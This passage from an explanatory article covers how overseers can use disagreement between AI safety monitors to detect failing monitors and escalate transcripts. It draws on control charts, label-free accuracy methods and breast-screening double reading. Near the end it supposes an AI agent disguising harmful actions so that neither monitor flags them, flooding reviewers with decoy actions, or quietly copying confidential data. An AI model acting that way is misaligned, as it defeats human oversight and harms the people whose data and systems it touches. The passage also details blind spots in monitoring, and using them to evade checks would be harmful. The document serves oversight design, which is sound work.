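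In the study, a model matched the researchers' agreed labels about as well as the two researchers had first matched each other, so the results don't show that models are worse than people at this task. But a team relying on the agreement between models would have overestimated how well the models' labels matched careful human judgment. In oversight, several monitors would make the equivalent mistake if they reached a confident verdict on a transcript that omits the decisive action.

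### Disagreement as a sign of error

Disagreement can still reveal mistakes that a model makes confidently. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, gave one model's answer to a second model and measured how low a probability the second model assigned to the answer's wording. They scored this signal by the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where 0.5 is chance. On a broad test of knowledge, the signal scored 0.73, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. On trivia questions without supporting text, the first model's uncertainty did slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.75.

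Whether the second model gives a different answer is a simpler signal and closer to a split between monitors. Among pairs of models that differed in accuracy by more than five percentage points, this signal scored 0.76 on the knowledge test and 0.90 on mathematics problems. It takes more computation because the second model has to produce its own answer.

Gorbett and Jana tested open models with at most eight billion parameters on questions that have known answers. Their signal failed when the second model had the same gaps in its knowledge as the first. For one pair on trivia questions with supporting text, the signal scored 0.42, worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85.

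This evidence is compatible with the low probability of harm after a split, because a monitor can also err by flagging a harmless transcript. In the running example, the first monitor makes 2,018 mistakes. The second disagrees with it on 1,974 of them, or 98%, but on only 2% of its correct verdicts. Disagreement is therefore a strong sign that one of the monitors is wrong. But 1,958 of those 1,974 mistakes are false flags, and only 16 are missed harm. If both monitors miss the same 20 harmful transcripts, the second still disagrees with 97% of the first's mistakes, but all of those are false flags.

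## When has the rate of disagreement risen above its baseline?

A single split in the running example is almost always a false flag, so it is weak evidence of harm. The number of splits is much better evidence of whether the monitors are working, because an overseer who knows how many splits working monitors produce can notice when that number changes, even without knowing which transcripts are harmful.

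### Measuring the baseline

Setting up a rate alarm takes five steps:

1. Record how often the monitors split on ordinary traffic, over a period when people have reviewed enough transcripts to be confident that nothing was wrong.
2. Keep separate counts for each type of task and each pair of raters.
3. Decide how often a false alarm is acceptable.
4. Work out the limit that gives that rate of false alarms.
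5. Measure the baseline again whenever someone changes a model, a prompt or the rubric.

The review matters because any fault present when the baseline is measured becomes part of the baseline. If one monitor was already flagging 4% of harmless transcripts instead of 2%, the overseer would record a split rate of 5.9% as normal, and the alarm would never reveal the problem. The sample also has to be large. An overseer can estimate the number of splits per 1,000 transcripts to within about four from a sample of 10,000, but only to within about 12 from a sample of 1,000.

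Counting disagreements separately for each type of task helps avoid mistaking a change in the mix of tasks for a change in the monitors. Suppose two monitors disagree on 3% of coding tasks and 7% of database tasks. If three-quarters of the tasks are coding and the rest are database tasks, the overall rate is 4%. If the proportions reverse, the rate rises to 6%, even though neither monitor has changed.

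### A limit for each batch

Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented control charts in the 1920s for a similar problem in factories, where some defects are normal and inspectors want to know when there are too many. A control chart plots the result for each batch against an upper and a lower limit. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*, a guide to charts for proportions, puts the limits three standard deviations either side of the expected rate. For a count of splits, the formula is:

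limits = n × p ± 3 × √(n × p × (1 − p))

Here n is the batch size and p is the baseline split rate. In the running example p is 0.0395, so a batch of 1,000 transcripts should contain 39.5 splits on average, with a standard deviation of 6.2. The limits are about 58 and 21 splits. If the splits are independent, two working monitors produce 58 or more in about one batch in 360, and 21 or fewer in about one in 1,300.

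Three standard deviations is only a convention. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, the manual for a common statistics package, also describes how to set limits from a chosen probability of a false alarm. An overseer willing to accept one false alarm in about 24 batches might lower the upper limit to 51. If one monitor's rate of false flags then doubled, 86% of batches would set off the alarm, compared with 55% at a limit of 58.

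Using a separate chart for each task type and rater pair adds to the false alarms. With 20 charts and the usual limits, the chance of at least one false alarm in any round of batches is about 7%.

### When splits come in clusters

The formula assumes that one split does not make another more likely, but real transcripts often arrive in groups of similar ones. An agent might work on one unusual database for an afternoon and produce 25 transcripts that all contain the same puzzling command. If the monitors disagree about that command, they may split on many of the 25.

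Suppose a batch of 1,000 consists of 40 such jobs with 25 transcripts each, and the correlation between splits within a job is 0.125. The variance is then 1 + 24 × 0.125 = 4 times as large as the formula gives, so the standard deviation doubles to 12.3 and the upper limit rises from 58 to about 76. An overseer who kept the limit at 58 would get a false alarm in roughly one in 14 batches.

A limit of 76 avoids those false alarms but also misses real faults. If one monitor's false flags doubled, only about one batch in nine would exceed it. Overseers should therefore calculate the spread from the counts in past batches instead of the formula. They can recover some of the lost sensitivity by using batches that cover more jobs.

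### What a rate alarm can detect

The next table returns to independent splits and shows how several changes would affect batches of 1,000:

| Change | Expected splits per batch | Batches that set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 0.4% |
| One monitor's rate of false flags doubles to 4% | 58.7 | 55% |
| One monitor's rate of false flags rises to 5% | 68.3 | 91% |
| One monitor stops flagging anything | 20.8 | 58% |
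| One monitor's sensitivity halves to 40% | 39.7 | 0.4% |
| Harmful transcripts become five times as common, at 0.5% | 40.6 | 0.5% |

The alarm would usually catch any of the changes in false flags within two batches. It would catch a monitor that had stopped working just as fast, but only because the chart has a lower limit.

The alarm barely responds to a rise in harm. Going from one harmful transcript per batch to five replaces four harmless transcripts, each with a 3.9% chance of a split, with four that each have a 32% chance. This raises the expected number of splits by only 1.1. For the expected count to reach the upper limit, a batch would need about 270,000 transcripts, about 1,350 of them harmful.

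Counting the transcripts that both monitors flag works much better for this purpose. In a batch of 10,000, the expected number of double flags rises from 10 to 36 when harm becomes five times as common, far above the upper limit of about 20. However, this depends on the monitors rarely flagging the same harmless transcripts. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, as in the earlier example, the expected number would rise from 121 to 150, still below the limit of 154.

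### Cumulative sums for small, lasting shifts

Control charts of this kind detect large changes quickly but small ones slowly, as the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* explains. If one monitor's rate of false flags rose from 2% to 2.5%, a batch would contain 44.3 splits on average. Only about 2.4% of batches would reach the 58 splits needed for an alarm, so the overseer would wait an average of 41 batches for one.

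One remedy is to add rules for suspicious patterns, such as several high counts close together. In an example from JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, another software guide, such rules shorten the wait to 10 batches but cause many more false alarms.

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses instead. According to Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, its main use is to detect gradual shifts. To watch for increases, the overseer updates a running total after each batch:

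new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + splits in this batch − expected splits − allowance)

The alarm goes off when the total passes a chosen limit. The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up in the total. It is commonly set to half the shift that the overseer wants to detect. For a shift of 4.8 splits, the allowance is 2.4, so each batch adds its number of splits minus 41.9. Batches with 45, 40, 49 and 46 splits would take the total to 3.1, 1.2, 8.3 and 12.4, even though none of these batches looks unusual alone.

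With a limit of 31, which is about five standard deviations, the chart would give false alarms about as rarely as the ordinary upper limit. It would detect the rise to 2.5% after about 12 batches on average instead of 41. It would not solve the problem with rare harm, because a fivefold rise adds only 1.1 splits per batch, which is less than the allowance, and the total would keep falling back to zero.

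### D3M

The charts so far compare two monitors. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement to check a single model. Their method, D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), compares a model's predictions with other predictions that the same model finds plausible. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** The developers train a classifier whose last layer produces a probability distribution over possible outputs instead of one fixed output. They can then sample many alternative sets of predictions from it.
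2. **Calibrate.** They draw a small random batch of familiar cases that they held back from training, and sample 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for it. For each set, they calculate the share of cases on which it differs from the model's main predictions, and they record the largest share. They repeat this for 1,000 batches.
3. **Deploy.** They calculate the same maximum for a batch of new cases. If it is at least as high as a chosen quantile of the 1,000 recorded values, D3M raises an alarm. With a target of 10% false alarms, the threshold is the 90th percentile.

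The method needs correct labels only during training, and the deployed system does not need to keep the training data. The method assumes that plausible versions of a model agree on familiar cases, where the training data determined the answer, and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets in which the new cases were known to make the model less accurate. The table shows how often it raised the alarm, along with the results for Detectron, an earlier method that needs the training data and further training during deployment:

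| Dataset | Change between training and deployment | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | D3M, 200 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Heart Disease | Patients from different hospitals | 38% | 69% | 99% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object | 40% | 74% | 99% | 83% |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from a different hospital | 89% | 99% | 100% | 96% |

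The method worked well with 200 cases but was erratic with small batches. On the heart disease data with 50 cases, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

They also used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. When they trained a model on older records and applied it to later ones, its performance hardly fell and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, performance fell sharply and D3M detected the change. An overseer wants an alarm that responds this way, since many changes in traffic do no damage.

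The detection rates probably overstate how well D3M works. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs that gave fewer than 10% false alarms on familiar data, and repeated the procedure until they had ten such runs. A user could apply the same check before deployment, since it needs only familiar cases. But the researchers also chose D3M's settings partly for how well it detected deterioration, and a user would rarely have examples of a failure before it happened.

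The paper's mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version of D3M that answers yes-or-no questions. They assume that the cases in a batch are independent and that the right answer to any given case stays the same, so that only the mix of cases changes. The second assumption would fail if a company rewrote its harm policy. The guarantees also don't ensure detection when a model deteriorates but its maximum disagreement is no higher on new cases than on familiar ones. D3M then detects the problem about as rarely as it gives false alarms, however many cases it is given. An accurate starting model makes this less likely.

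Overseers who use monitors through another company's service usually can't retrain the last layer, but they can still use the calibration stage. They can draw 1,000 random batches from reviewed transcripts, count the disagreements in each, and set the limit at a high quantile of those counts. If they draw whole jobs instead of single transcripts, the limit also allows for disagreements that cluster within jobs.

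### Estimating error rates without labels

A rate alarm shows that something has changed, but not how accurate the monitors are now. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, describes accuracy as extremely hard, and often impossible, to estimate without correct labels. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to do it in 1979, for doctors whose correct diagnoses nobody knew. Applied to monitors, it works like this:

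1. Guess whether each transcript is harmful, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate the prevalence of harm and each monitor's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those figures and Bayes' rule to calculate a new probability of harm for each transcript.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the figures stop changing.

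The method needs at least three monitors unless the overseer has other information. Two monitors can produce four combinations of verdicts, and since the shares add up to 100%, the overseer has only three independent numbers to estimate five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. The counts in the running example would be the same if 1% of transcripts were harmful and each monitor caught only 27% of them and had a specificity of 98.2%. With three monitors, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns.

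Dawid and Skene's method is unreliable when monitors' errors are correlated, because it assumes that monitors err independently given a transcript's true label. Suppose three monitors each catch the same 80 of 100 harmful transcripts and miss the same 20. The method can't distinguish those 20 from harmless transcripts that no monitor flagged. It would therefore estimate that about 80 transcripts were harmful and that each monitor's sensitivity was nearly 100%, when it was actually 80%.

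Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give an example with three AI judges in which the first and third usually vote together and the second usually votes the other way. In one case, the first judge votes no and the other two vote yes. If the judges were independent, the probability that the right answer is yes would be 96.8%, but it is actually 3.8%, because this unusual pattern is 25 times as likely when the answer is no. The example is extreme, since the first and third judges are wrong more often than right.

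Their tests on real data show smaller but useful differences. Six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, assessed the relevance of passages, the toxicity of comments and the accuracy of summaries. On relevance, a weighted vote that assumed the judges were independent was right 82% of the time, while a model that estimated the dependence between them was right 90% of the time. The figures were 72% and 79% for toxicity, and 61% and 68% for summaries. Neither method used labels.

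Asking for more verdicts does not always help. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that if reviewers share a lasting bias, a system that assumes they are independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. They also show that repeated checks sometimes cannot distinguish a correct label from a wrong one that the reviewers favour. Asking for a fresh label, instead of asking whether the existing one is right, can resolve some of these cases.

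### What disagreement alone can prove

Another approach avoids assumptions about independence and considers only what the verdicts logically rule out. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two raters who disagree cannot both be entirely correct.

Counting the splits gives a stronger result. One monitor is wrong in each split, so the two monitors made at least 3,948 mistakes in the running example, and at least one of them made 1,974 or more. An overseer who required both monitors to be right 99% of the time would know that at least one fell short, without having any correct labels. Each monitor actually made 2,018 mistakes, so the bound is close. But the same counts could occur if no transcript were harmful and every flag were false, so the overseer cannot conclude from them that either monitor misses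 harm.

Corrada-Emmanuel turns this reasoning into an alarm for raters with any number of labels. The overseer sets a minimum accuracy that every rater must reach on every label. The method goes through every possible count of cases for each correct label, and checks whether the raters' totals allow them all to reach the minimum. If no set of counts allows this, at least one rater has fallen below the minimum on at least one label.

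To illustrate the alarm, Corrada-Emmanuel uses 25 comparisons of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. The benchmark's authors preferred answer A five times and answer B ten times, and called ten ties. GPT-4 preferred A four times and B 18 times, and called three ties. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would go off for any required accuracy above 46%.

That figure appears to be too low. Suppose A was really better in six cases and B in 15, with four ties. The authors could then have been right on five of the six, ten of the 15 and all four ties, while GPT-4 could have been right on four, 15 and three. Both would be right at least two-thirds of the time on every label, so the alarm should go off only if the required accuracy is above 67%. The principle still holds, but the alarm can rule out false positives only if its threshold is correct.

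*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) explains that correlated errors do not undermine the alarm's logic, because the possible explanations include those in which raters share mistakes. However, the alarm cannot identify which rater is at fault or detect raters who agree on a wrong answer. It is useful for checking a minimum standard, but a control chart is more sensitive to change, because monitors can get much worse before it becomes logically impossible that they meet the standard.

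### A baseline that drifts

A baseline that updates automatically, for example to the average of the previous four weeks, can hide slow deterioration because it rises along with the rate of disagreement. Automatic updating does save work and allow for gradual changes in traffic.

Suppose the overseer checks one batch of 1,000 transcripts a week, and one monitor's rate of false flags rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, from 2% to 4% over 20 weeks. The expected count then rises by about one split a week. The four-week average stays only about 2.4 splits below the current expected count, a gap far smaller than the normal variation between batches. By week 20 the expected count has risen from 39.5 to 58.7, but the rolling limit has risen from 58 to about 78. If the limit had stayed at 58, more than half of batches would now set off the alarm.

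The simplest solution is to freeze the baseline and change it only after a review. The University of Minnesota Morris describes a similar choice between limits estimated from the data and limits based on a fixed standard, and notes that people most often use the fixed standard when they monitor results as they come in. D3M also keeps the values it recorded during calibration.

A frozen baseline will eventually trigger alarms because the traffic has changed, so an overseer also needs a way to tell whether the traffic or the monitors changed. One way is to keep a fixed reference set of a few thousand reviewed transcripts and rerun the monitors on it every week. Since these transcripts never change, a lasting rise in disagreement on them must come from the monitors. If disagreement rises on live traffic but not on the reference set, the new transcripts are the more likely cause.

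The reference set can also include transcripts known to be harmful, which would reveal the loss of sensitivity that the rate alarm misses. A monitor with 80% sensitivity should flag about 160 of 200 such transcripts. If its sensitivity halved, it would flag about 80, a drop too large to be random variation.

A reference set goes out of date as agents take on work that its transcripts don't cover. The overseer can add newly reviewed transcripts at fixed intervals, but should run the old and new sets side by side for a while before retiring any old transcripts. When a developer replaces a monitor, the overseer can also run the old and new versions on the same transcripts to see which verdicts changed, and have someone check those verdicts before accepting a higher rate of disagreement as normal.

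## What does breast screening show about sending disagreements to a third reader?

Breast screening programmes in Europe have used a single-case disagreement alarm for decades. Two specialists, called readers, each examine a woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group makes the final decision, a step called arbitration. Few of the women screened have breast cancer, and biopsies and later diagnoses show which decisions were right.

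### How often readers disagree

In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) used the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 centres in England. Screening found cancer in 0.86% of them. When second readers could not see the first reader's decision, first readers recalled 5.09% of women, second readers recalled 4.73%, and the two disagreed about 3.57%.

That split rate is close to the two monitors' 3.95% in the running example, but the readers' decisions overlap much more. About 3.1% of women were recalled by both readers, which gives a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.03 for the monitors. Much of this overlap is shared false alarms, since screening found no cancer in at least seven in ten of the women both readers recalled.

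*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found no significant association between how much a pair of readers agreed and the pair's rate of cancers found or rate of recalls. The study covered 83,265 examinations from one Scottish centre, where 11 readers worked in 81 pairings. Agreement within pairs, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.21 to 0.96 and averaged 0.58.

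This is weak evidence that agreement doesn't matter. The average pair read about 1,000 examinations, which contained about nine cancers, and one pair read only 118. With numbers this small, chance alone makes detection rates vary widely between pairs. The study also had no data on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, so it could not count the cancers that both readers missed.

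Pairs of readers who agreed less sent more cases to arbitration. A pair with a kappa of 0.4 sent 36 more cases per 1,000 than a pair with a kappa of 0.8. This is partly arithmetic, because kappa and the number of disagreements are calculated from the same verdicts.

### The influence of a visible first opinion

In Scotland, the second reader can look up the first reader's decision. de Vries and colleagues found higher agreement when the first reader was more experienced, and lower agreement when the second reader was. The records don't show which second readers looked, but the pattern suggests that less experienced readers followed more experienced ones.

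Cooper and colleagues had better evidence, because English centres differ in whether they hide the first reader's decision from the second. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible, a rate about one-seventh lower. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, visibility made almost no difference.

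Agreement between readers, measured by kappa, works out slightly higher when the second reader can see the first reader's decision (0.66) than when it is hidden (0.62), but the results were no better. Many centres send only disagreements to arbitration, so when a second reader copies a mistaken recall, nobody checks it. After arbitration, centres recalled 4.16% of women when the first decision was visible and 3.96% when it was hidden. They found cancer in 20.6% and 22.1% of the recalled women respectively. The share of all screened women found to have cancer hardly differed.

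Hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader may not explain the whole difference. Where the decision was hidden, first readers also recalled fewer women, although they had no earlier decision to copy. However, the lower recall rate still appeared in an analysis restricted to six centres that used both methods.

The same kind of copying would do more damage in the running example. Suppose the second monitor is shown the first monitor's flags and copies one in seven of those it would otherwise have rejected. The number of transcripts that both monitors flag rises from 104 to 386, and the probability that such a transcript is harmful falls from 62% to 17%. Splits fall from 3,948 to 3,666, which looks like an improvement if splits are the only measure.

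### What arbitration finds

Several British and Irish units describe their own results in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). Christine Robinson and Norlinda Johnston reviewed two years of arbitration at one unit in Northern Ireland, where readers had disagreed about 815 women. Arbiters recalled 312 of them, and 40 had cancer.

Arbitration therefore found one cancer for every 20 splits, about six times the rate in the running example, where one split in 123 involves harm. It also spared 503 women further tests. Robinson and Johnston don't report how many of those women later developed cancer, but they do report that the unit's overall rate of interval cancers stayed within national standards.

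Cancers that only one reader notices can be dangerous. A unit in Swindon counted 132 of them over five years. Three-quarters were invasive, and 28% of the invasive ones were grade 3, the most aggressive grade.

More disagreements don't necessarily lead to more cancers found, though. A Scottish hospital service also uses double reading outside routine screening, in its clinics for women with symptoms. In one year, an experienced team disagreed on 36 of 4,654 mammograms, and arbitration led to four cancer diagnoses. In a later year, a less experienced team disagreed on 92 of 3,738, and arbitration led to three. The yield fell from one cancer per nine disagreements to one per 31. The cancer counts are tiny, but the arbiters clearly had more work.

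Some units also arbitrate cases where both readers want a recall. A unit in Plymouth began doing this for nearly all recalls of women attending their first screen. Over about five years, its recall rate for these women fell from 12.4% to 8.4%, and it found more cancers per 1,000 women. Other changes during those years may have contributed, but the result is consistent with readers sharing many false positives, which an alarm triggered only by disagreement would miss.

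### When AI replaces or joins a reader

Researchers have tested AI in several positions within double reading. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, simulated replacing the second reader with AI in 275,900 past examinations from Britain and Hungary. Several of these researchers worked for the company that makes the AI system. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, did the same with the records of 45,602 women from two London centres, but asked 22 readers to arbitrate the resulting cases.

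In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added AI as a third reader alongside the two human readers for 15,356 women in Germany. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists a first reading by either AI or another radiologist, then had them make the final decision without arbitration.

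The table compares the results without and with AI:

| Study | Cases sent to arbitration | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, British sites | From 3.3% to 12.3%, both countries together | 3.8%, no change | From 8.8 to 8.6 per 1,000 |
| Sharma and colleagues, Hungarian sites | As above | From 9.2% to 7.8% | From 7.7 to 7.6 per 1,000 |
| Warren and colleagues, first centre | From 3.9% to 9.4% | From 4.3% to 3.7% | From 7.3 to 7.6 per 1,000 |
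| Warren and colleagues, second centre | From 11.3% to 13.8% | From 4.1% to 4.2% | From 7.9 to 8.0 per 1,000 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | From 9.1% to 14.7% | From 4.5% to 5.5% | From 6.8 to 7.5 per 1,000 |
| Sossavi and colleagues | No arbitration; splits rose from 7.2% to 19.7% | From 16.8% to 20.8% | From 90.7% to 85.2% of cancers |

The second London centre and the German programme also arbitrate cases that both readers would recall, which raises their arbitration rates. The figures from Sossavi and colleagues come from a set of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The researchers adjusted the recall rates to a realistic prevalence, but the adjusted rates are still far above those of a working programme.

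Arbitration increased everywhere, mainly because the AI systems raised more false alarms. At the British sites in the simulation, AI wrongly flagged about 10% of women without cancer, compared with 3% to 5% for the first readers. People still had less work overall because AI did all the second readings. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the workload would fall by 45% if arbitrating a case takes as long as an ordinary reading, and by 30% if it takes four times as long. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, another study of AI as second reader, ordinary readings fell by 46% while arbitration readings rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408.

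AI flagged 111 of the 373 interval cancers in the simulation, whereas the first readers had flagged 26. Only 27 of the 111 led to a recall after simulated arbitration, but the simulation's design made a low number almost inevitable. If both original readers had cleared a woman, no arbitration had taken place, so the researchers settled the new disagreement with the second reader's original decision, which was always to clear her.

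Warren and colleagues tested whether real arbiters would do better. Before arbitration, the first reader and AI together flagged 32.4% of interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. Arbitration reduced these figures to 8.8% and 5.9%, which removed most of AI's advantage.

In all, the arbiters overruled AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and the next screening round found 52. The arbiters had some grounds for these decisions. Expert radiologists had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the women, and in 36 of those cases AI had marked the wrong place. For many of the 93 women, the arbiters could also compare the new mammograms with earlier ones, which the AI system did not use. About 93% of all the cases that went to arbitration involved no cancer, so the arbiters had good reason to doubt a flag.

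Knowing that an opinion comes from AI can also change how people treat it. In half of the cases, Sossavi and colleagues told second readers whether AI or a radiologist had made the first reading. Second readers corrected 19.1% of first-reading errors when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not. For equally wrong first readings, they were about twice as likely to reach the right decision if the reading came from AI. But they also dismissed 13 correct warnings from AI and none from radiologists.

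In the German study, the two human readers sent 1,403 cases to a consensus meeting, which resulted in 689 recalls and 105 detected cancers. Adding AI as an extra reader raised these numbers to 2,264 cases, 838 recalls and 115 cancers. That is one cancer for every 13 cases the human readers sent, but only one for every 86 that AI added. The overall rate of one in 20 therefore overstates the yield of the added cases.

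The type of cancer matters too. Nine of the ten extra cancers were invasive, and all nine had features typical of slow-growing tumours, some of which might never have harmed the patient. AI also missed 13 cancers that the human readers caught, including four triple-negative cancers, which are an aggressive type. Lehnen and colleagues caution that these numbers are too small for firm conclusions about which cancers AI misses. They also had no follow-up data to show which cancers all three readers had missed.

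An extra AI-assisted review can sometimes find a cancer that arbitration missed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which such a review found 11 cancers that routine double reading had missed. Four of those cases had already been through arbitration.

### What carries over to AI oversight

Independent first verdicts are easier to arrange for monitors than for radiologists, since a developer can leave the first monitor's verdict out of the second monitor's prompt. Deciding what the arbiter should see is harder. The reasons behind a flag help the arbiter check it, but the name of the monitor that raised it might lead the arbiter to trust or dismiss the flag too quickly. An overseer could test this by hiding the name in a random half of cases, much as Sossavi and colleagues did.

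The burden on arbiters could be heavier in AI oversight. If the second monitor in the running example caught 80% of harmful transcripts but wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, the rate at which AI wrongly flagged women at the British sites, splits would rise from 3,948 to about 11,600, and only 32 of those would involve harm. In breast screening, AI saved enough ordinary readings to make up for the extra arbitration. A second monitor usually doesn't replace a human reader, so every split it adds means more work.

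Yield is a better measure of a disagreement rule than agreement between raters because it relates the harm found to the work required. An overseer considering another monitor should calculate the yield of the cases it would add, as one can with the German figures. However, yield counts only the harm that arbiters recognise. The 93 women whose cancers the London arbiters dismissed would have counted as correct rejections if nobody had followed them up.

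Breast screening can correct for this because most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms or show up at a later screen. Warren and colleagues had more than three years of follow-up. If an AI agent quietly copies confidential data and every reviewer misses it, the overseer may never find out. A woman with a slow-growing tumour may also return for another screen in time for treatment, but a monitoring system may not get a second chance.

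Breast cancer also looks much the same from one year to the next, so a programme can learn from several years of results. Agents and monitors can change within months, and a rule's yield may change with them. Screening has a milder version of this problem. Warren and colleagues cite a case in which a software upgrade to X-ray equipment changed an AI system's performance.

Finally, an AI agent, unlike a tumour, might try to fool those checking it. If it had learned what its two monitors look for, it might disguise a harmful action so that neither would flag it. It might also produce many harmless but suspicious-looking actions to use up the arbiters' time.

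## Which split cases should be escalated?

Whether a split is worth reviewing depends on how often such reviews find a problem and how much harm a missed problem could do. That harm could range from a lost test file to a leak of every customer's records.

### The cost rule

An overseer should review a case when:

probability of harm given the verdicts × loss from missing it > cost of a review

If the loss is measured in reviews, the smallest loss that justifies a review is 1 divided by the probability of harm. In the running example, this gives:

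| Verdicts | Probability of harm | Review if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 62% | 1.6 reviews |
| Exactly one flags | 0.8% | 123 reviews |
| Neither flags | 1 in 24,000 | 24,000 reviews |

If each review takes ten minutes, escalating a split case makes sense when a missed incident would do more damage than losing 21 hours of reviewers' time. For a transcript that neither monitor flagged, the threshold is 4,000 hours.

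The rule assumes that a review always prevents the loss, but reviewers can overlook harm, as the arbiters in breast screening did. If they recognise only 80% of harmful transcripts, the threshold for a split rises from 123 reviews to 154. A review can also come too late. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. The loss in the rule should include only damage that a review could still prevent.

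### A fixed review budget

Most overseers cannot review every case that passes this test. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them after automated filtering. OpenAI's published figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' transcripts go to further review. In the running example, that rate would allow between one and ten reviews, which would not cover even the 104 transcripts that both monitors flag.

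With a fixed budget, the overseer should review cases in order of the expected loss that a review would avoid, highest first. If reviews differ in length, the order should depend on the loss avoided per minute. A split can rank above a double flag. For example, a double flag has an expected loss of about 6 reviews if a miss would lose the equivalent of 10, while a split has an expected loss of about 41 if a miss would lose the equivalent of 5,000.

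A tight budget also raises the threshold. Suppose the last case that reviewers have time for has an expected loss equal to the cost of 8 reviews. A split case then needs a potential loss of about 990 reviews, rather than 123, to be worth escalating. The overseer also has a reason to hire more reviewers, since one more review would avoid a loss of about eight times its cost.

Another option is to send splits to a stronger AI reviewer before any person sees them. Suppose this reviewer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and its errors are independent of the monitors'. Of the 3,948 splits, it would pass on 29 harmful transcripts and 39 harmless ones. People would then spend about 11 hours reading instead of 658, but three more incidents would go undetected. That number would be higher if the AI reviewer missed the same kinds of harm as the monitor that cleared the transcript.

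The ranking matters most when flags suddenly increase. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident with 5,000 flags could take years to clear at 50 reviews a week, although they accept that a company could speed up in an emergency. If reviewers took cases in order of arrival, the case of an agent that was still doing damage could wait behind thousands of transcripts from finished runs.

### A step-by-step rule

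A full escalation rule for splits could work like this:

1. Adjust for each monitor's strictness. On the same sample of ordinary transcripts, find the cut-off at which each monitor flags an equal share, such as 2%.
2. Record which monitors flagged the transcript, and look up how often that pattern has turned out to be harmful for the same type of task.
3. Multiply this probability by the loss that a review could still prevent.
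4. Send forward any credible flag for severe harm, even if every other monitor disagrees. A flag is credible if it names a specific action that someone can check in the transcript.
5. Rank the remaining splits by expected loss and review them until the budget runs out. Leave the rest in the pool for random audits.

The second step requires knowing which monitors flagged a transcript as well as how many did. If the second monitor's specificity is 95% instead of 98%, a transcript that only the first monitor flags has a 1 in 120 chance of being harmful, while one that only the second flags has a 1 in 307 chance.

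These probabilities are hard to estimate precisely. If reviewers read 200 random splits and find two harmful ones, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3.6%. The smallest loss that justifies a review could then be from 28 to about 830 times the cost of a review. A team with little data should group similar types of task until it has reviewed more cases.

The fourth step keeps a majority vote from dismissing a lone flag. With a third monitor of the same quality, about 5,770 transcripts would receive exactly one flag, and a majority vote would clear all of them. About ten would be harmful, or one in 600, so reviewing a lone flag is worthwhile if missing a harmful transcript would be more than 600 times as bad as doing one review. The cost rule alone would escalate such cases if the overseer knew the probabilities. But the most severe harms are usually too rare for anyone to estimate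 their probability reliably, so they need a separate rule.

A monitor that flags routine actions as catastrophes could fill the queue under this rule. The overseer should record how often each monitor's severe flags are correct, and fix or replace any monitor whose severe flags rarely are.

Two splits show how the steps fit together. Suppose past reviews found harm in 12 of 2,348 splits on code-editing tasks and in 20 of 1,600 splits on database tasks. After the adjustment for strictness, the first monitor's cut-off is 7 and the second's is 6. The overseer estimates the losses.

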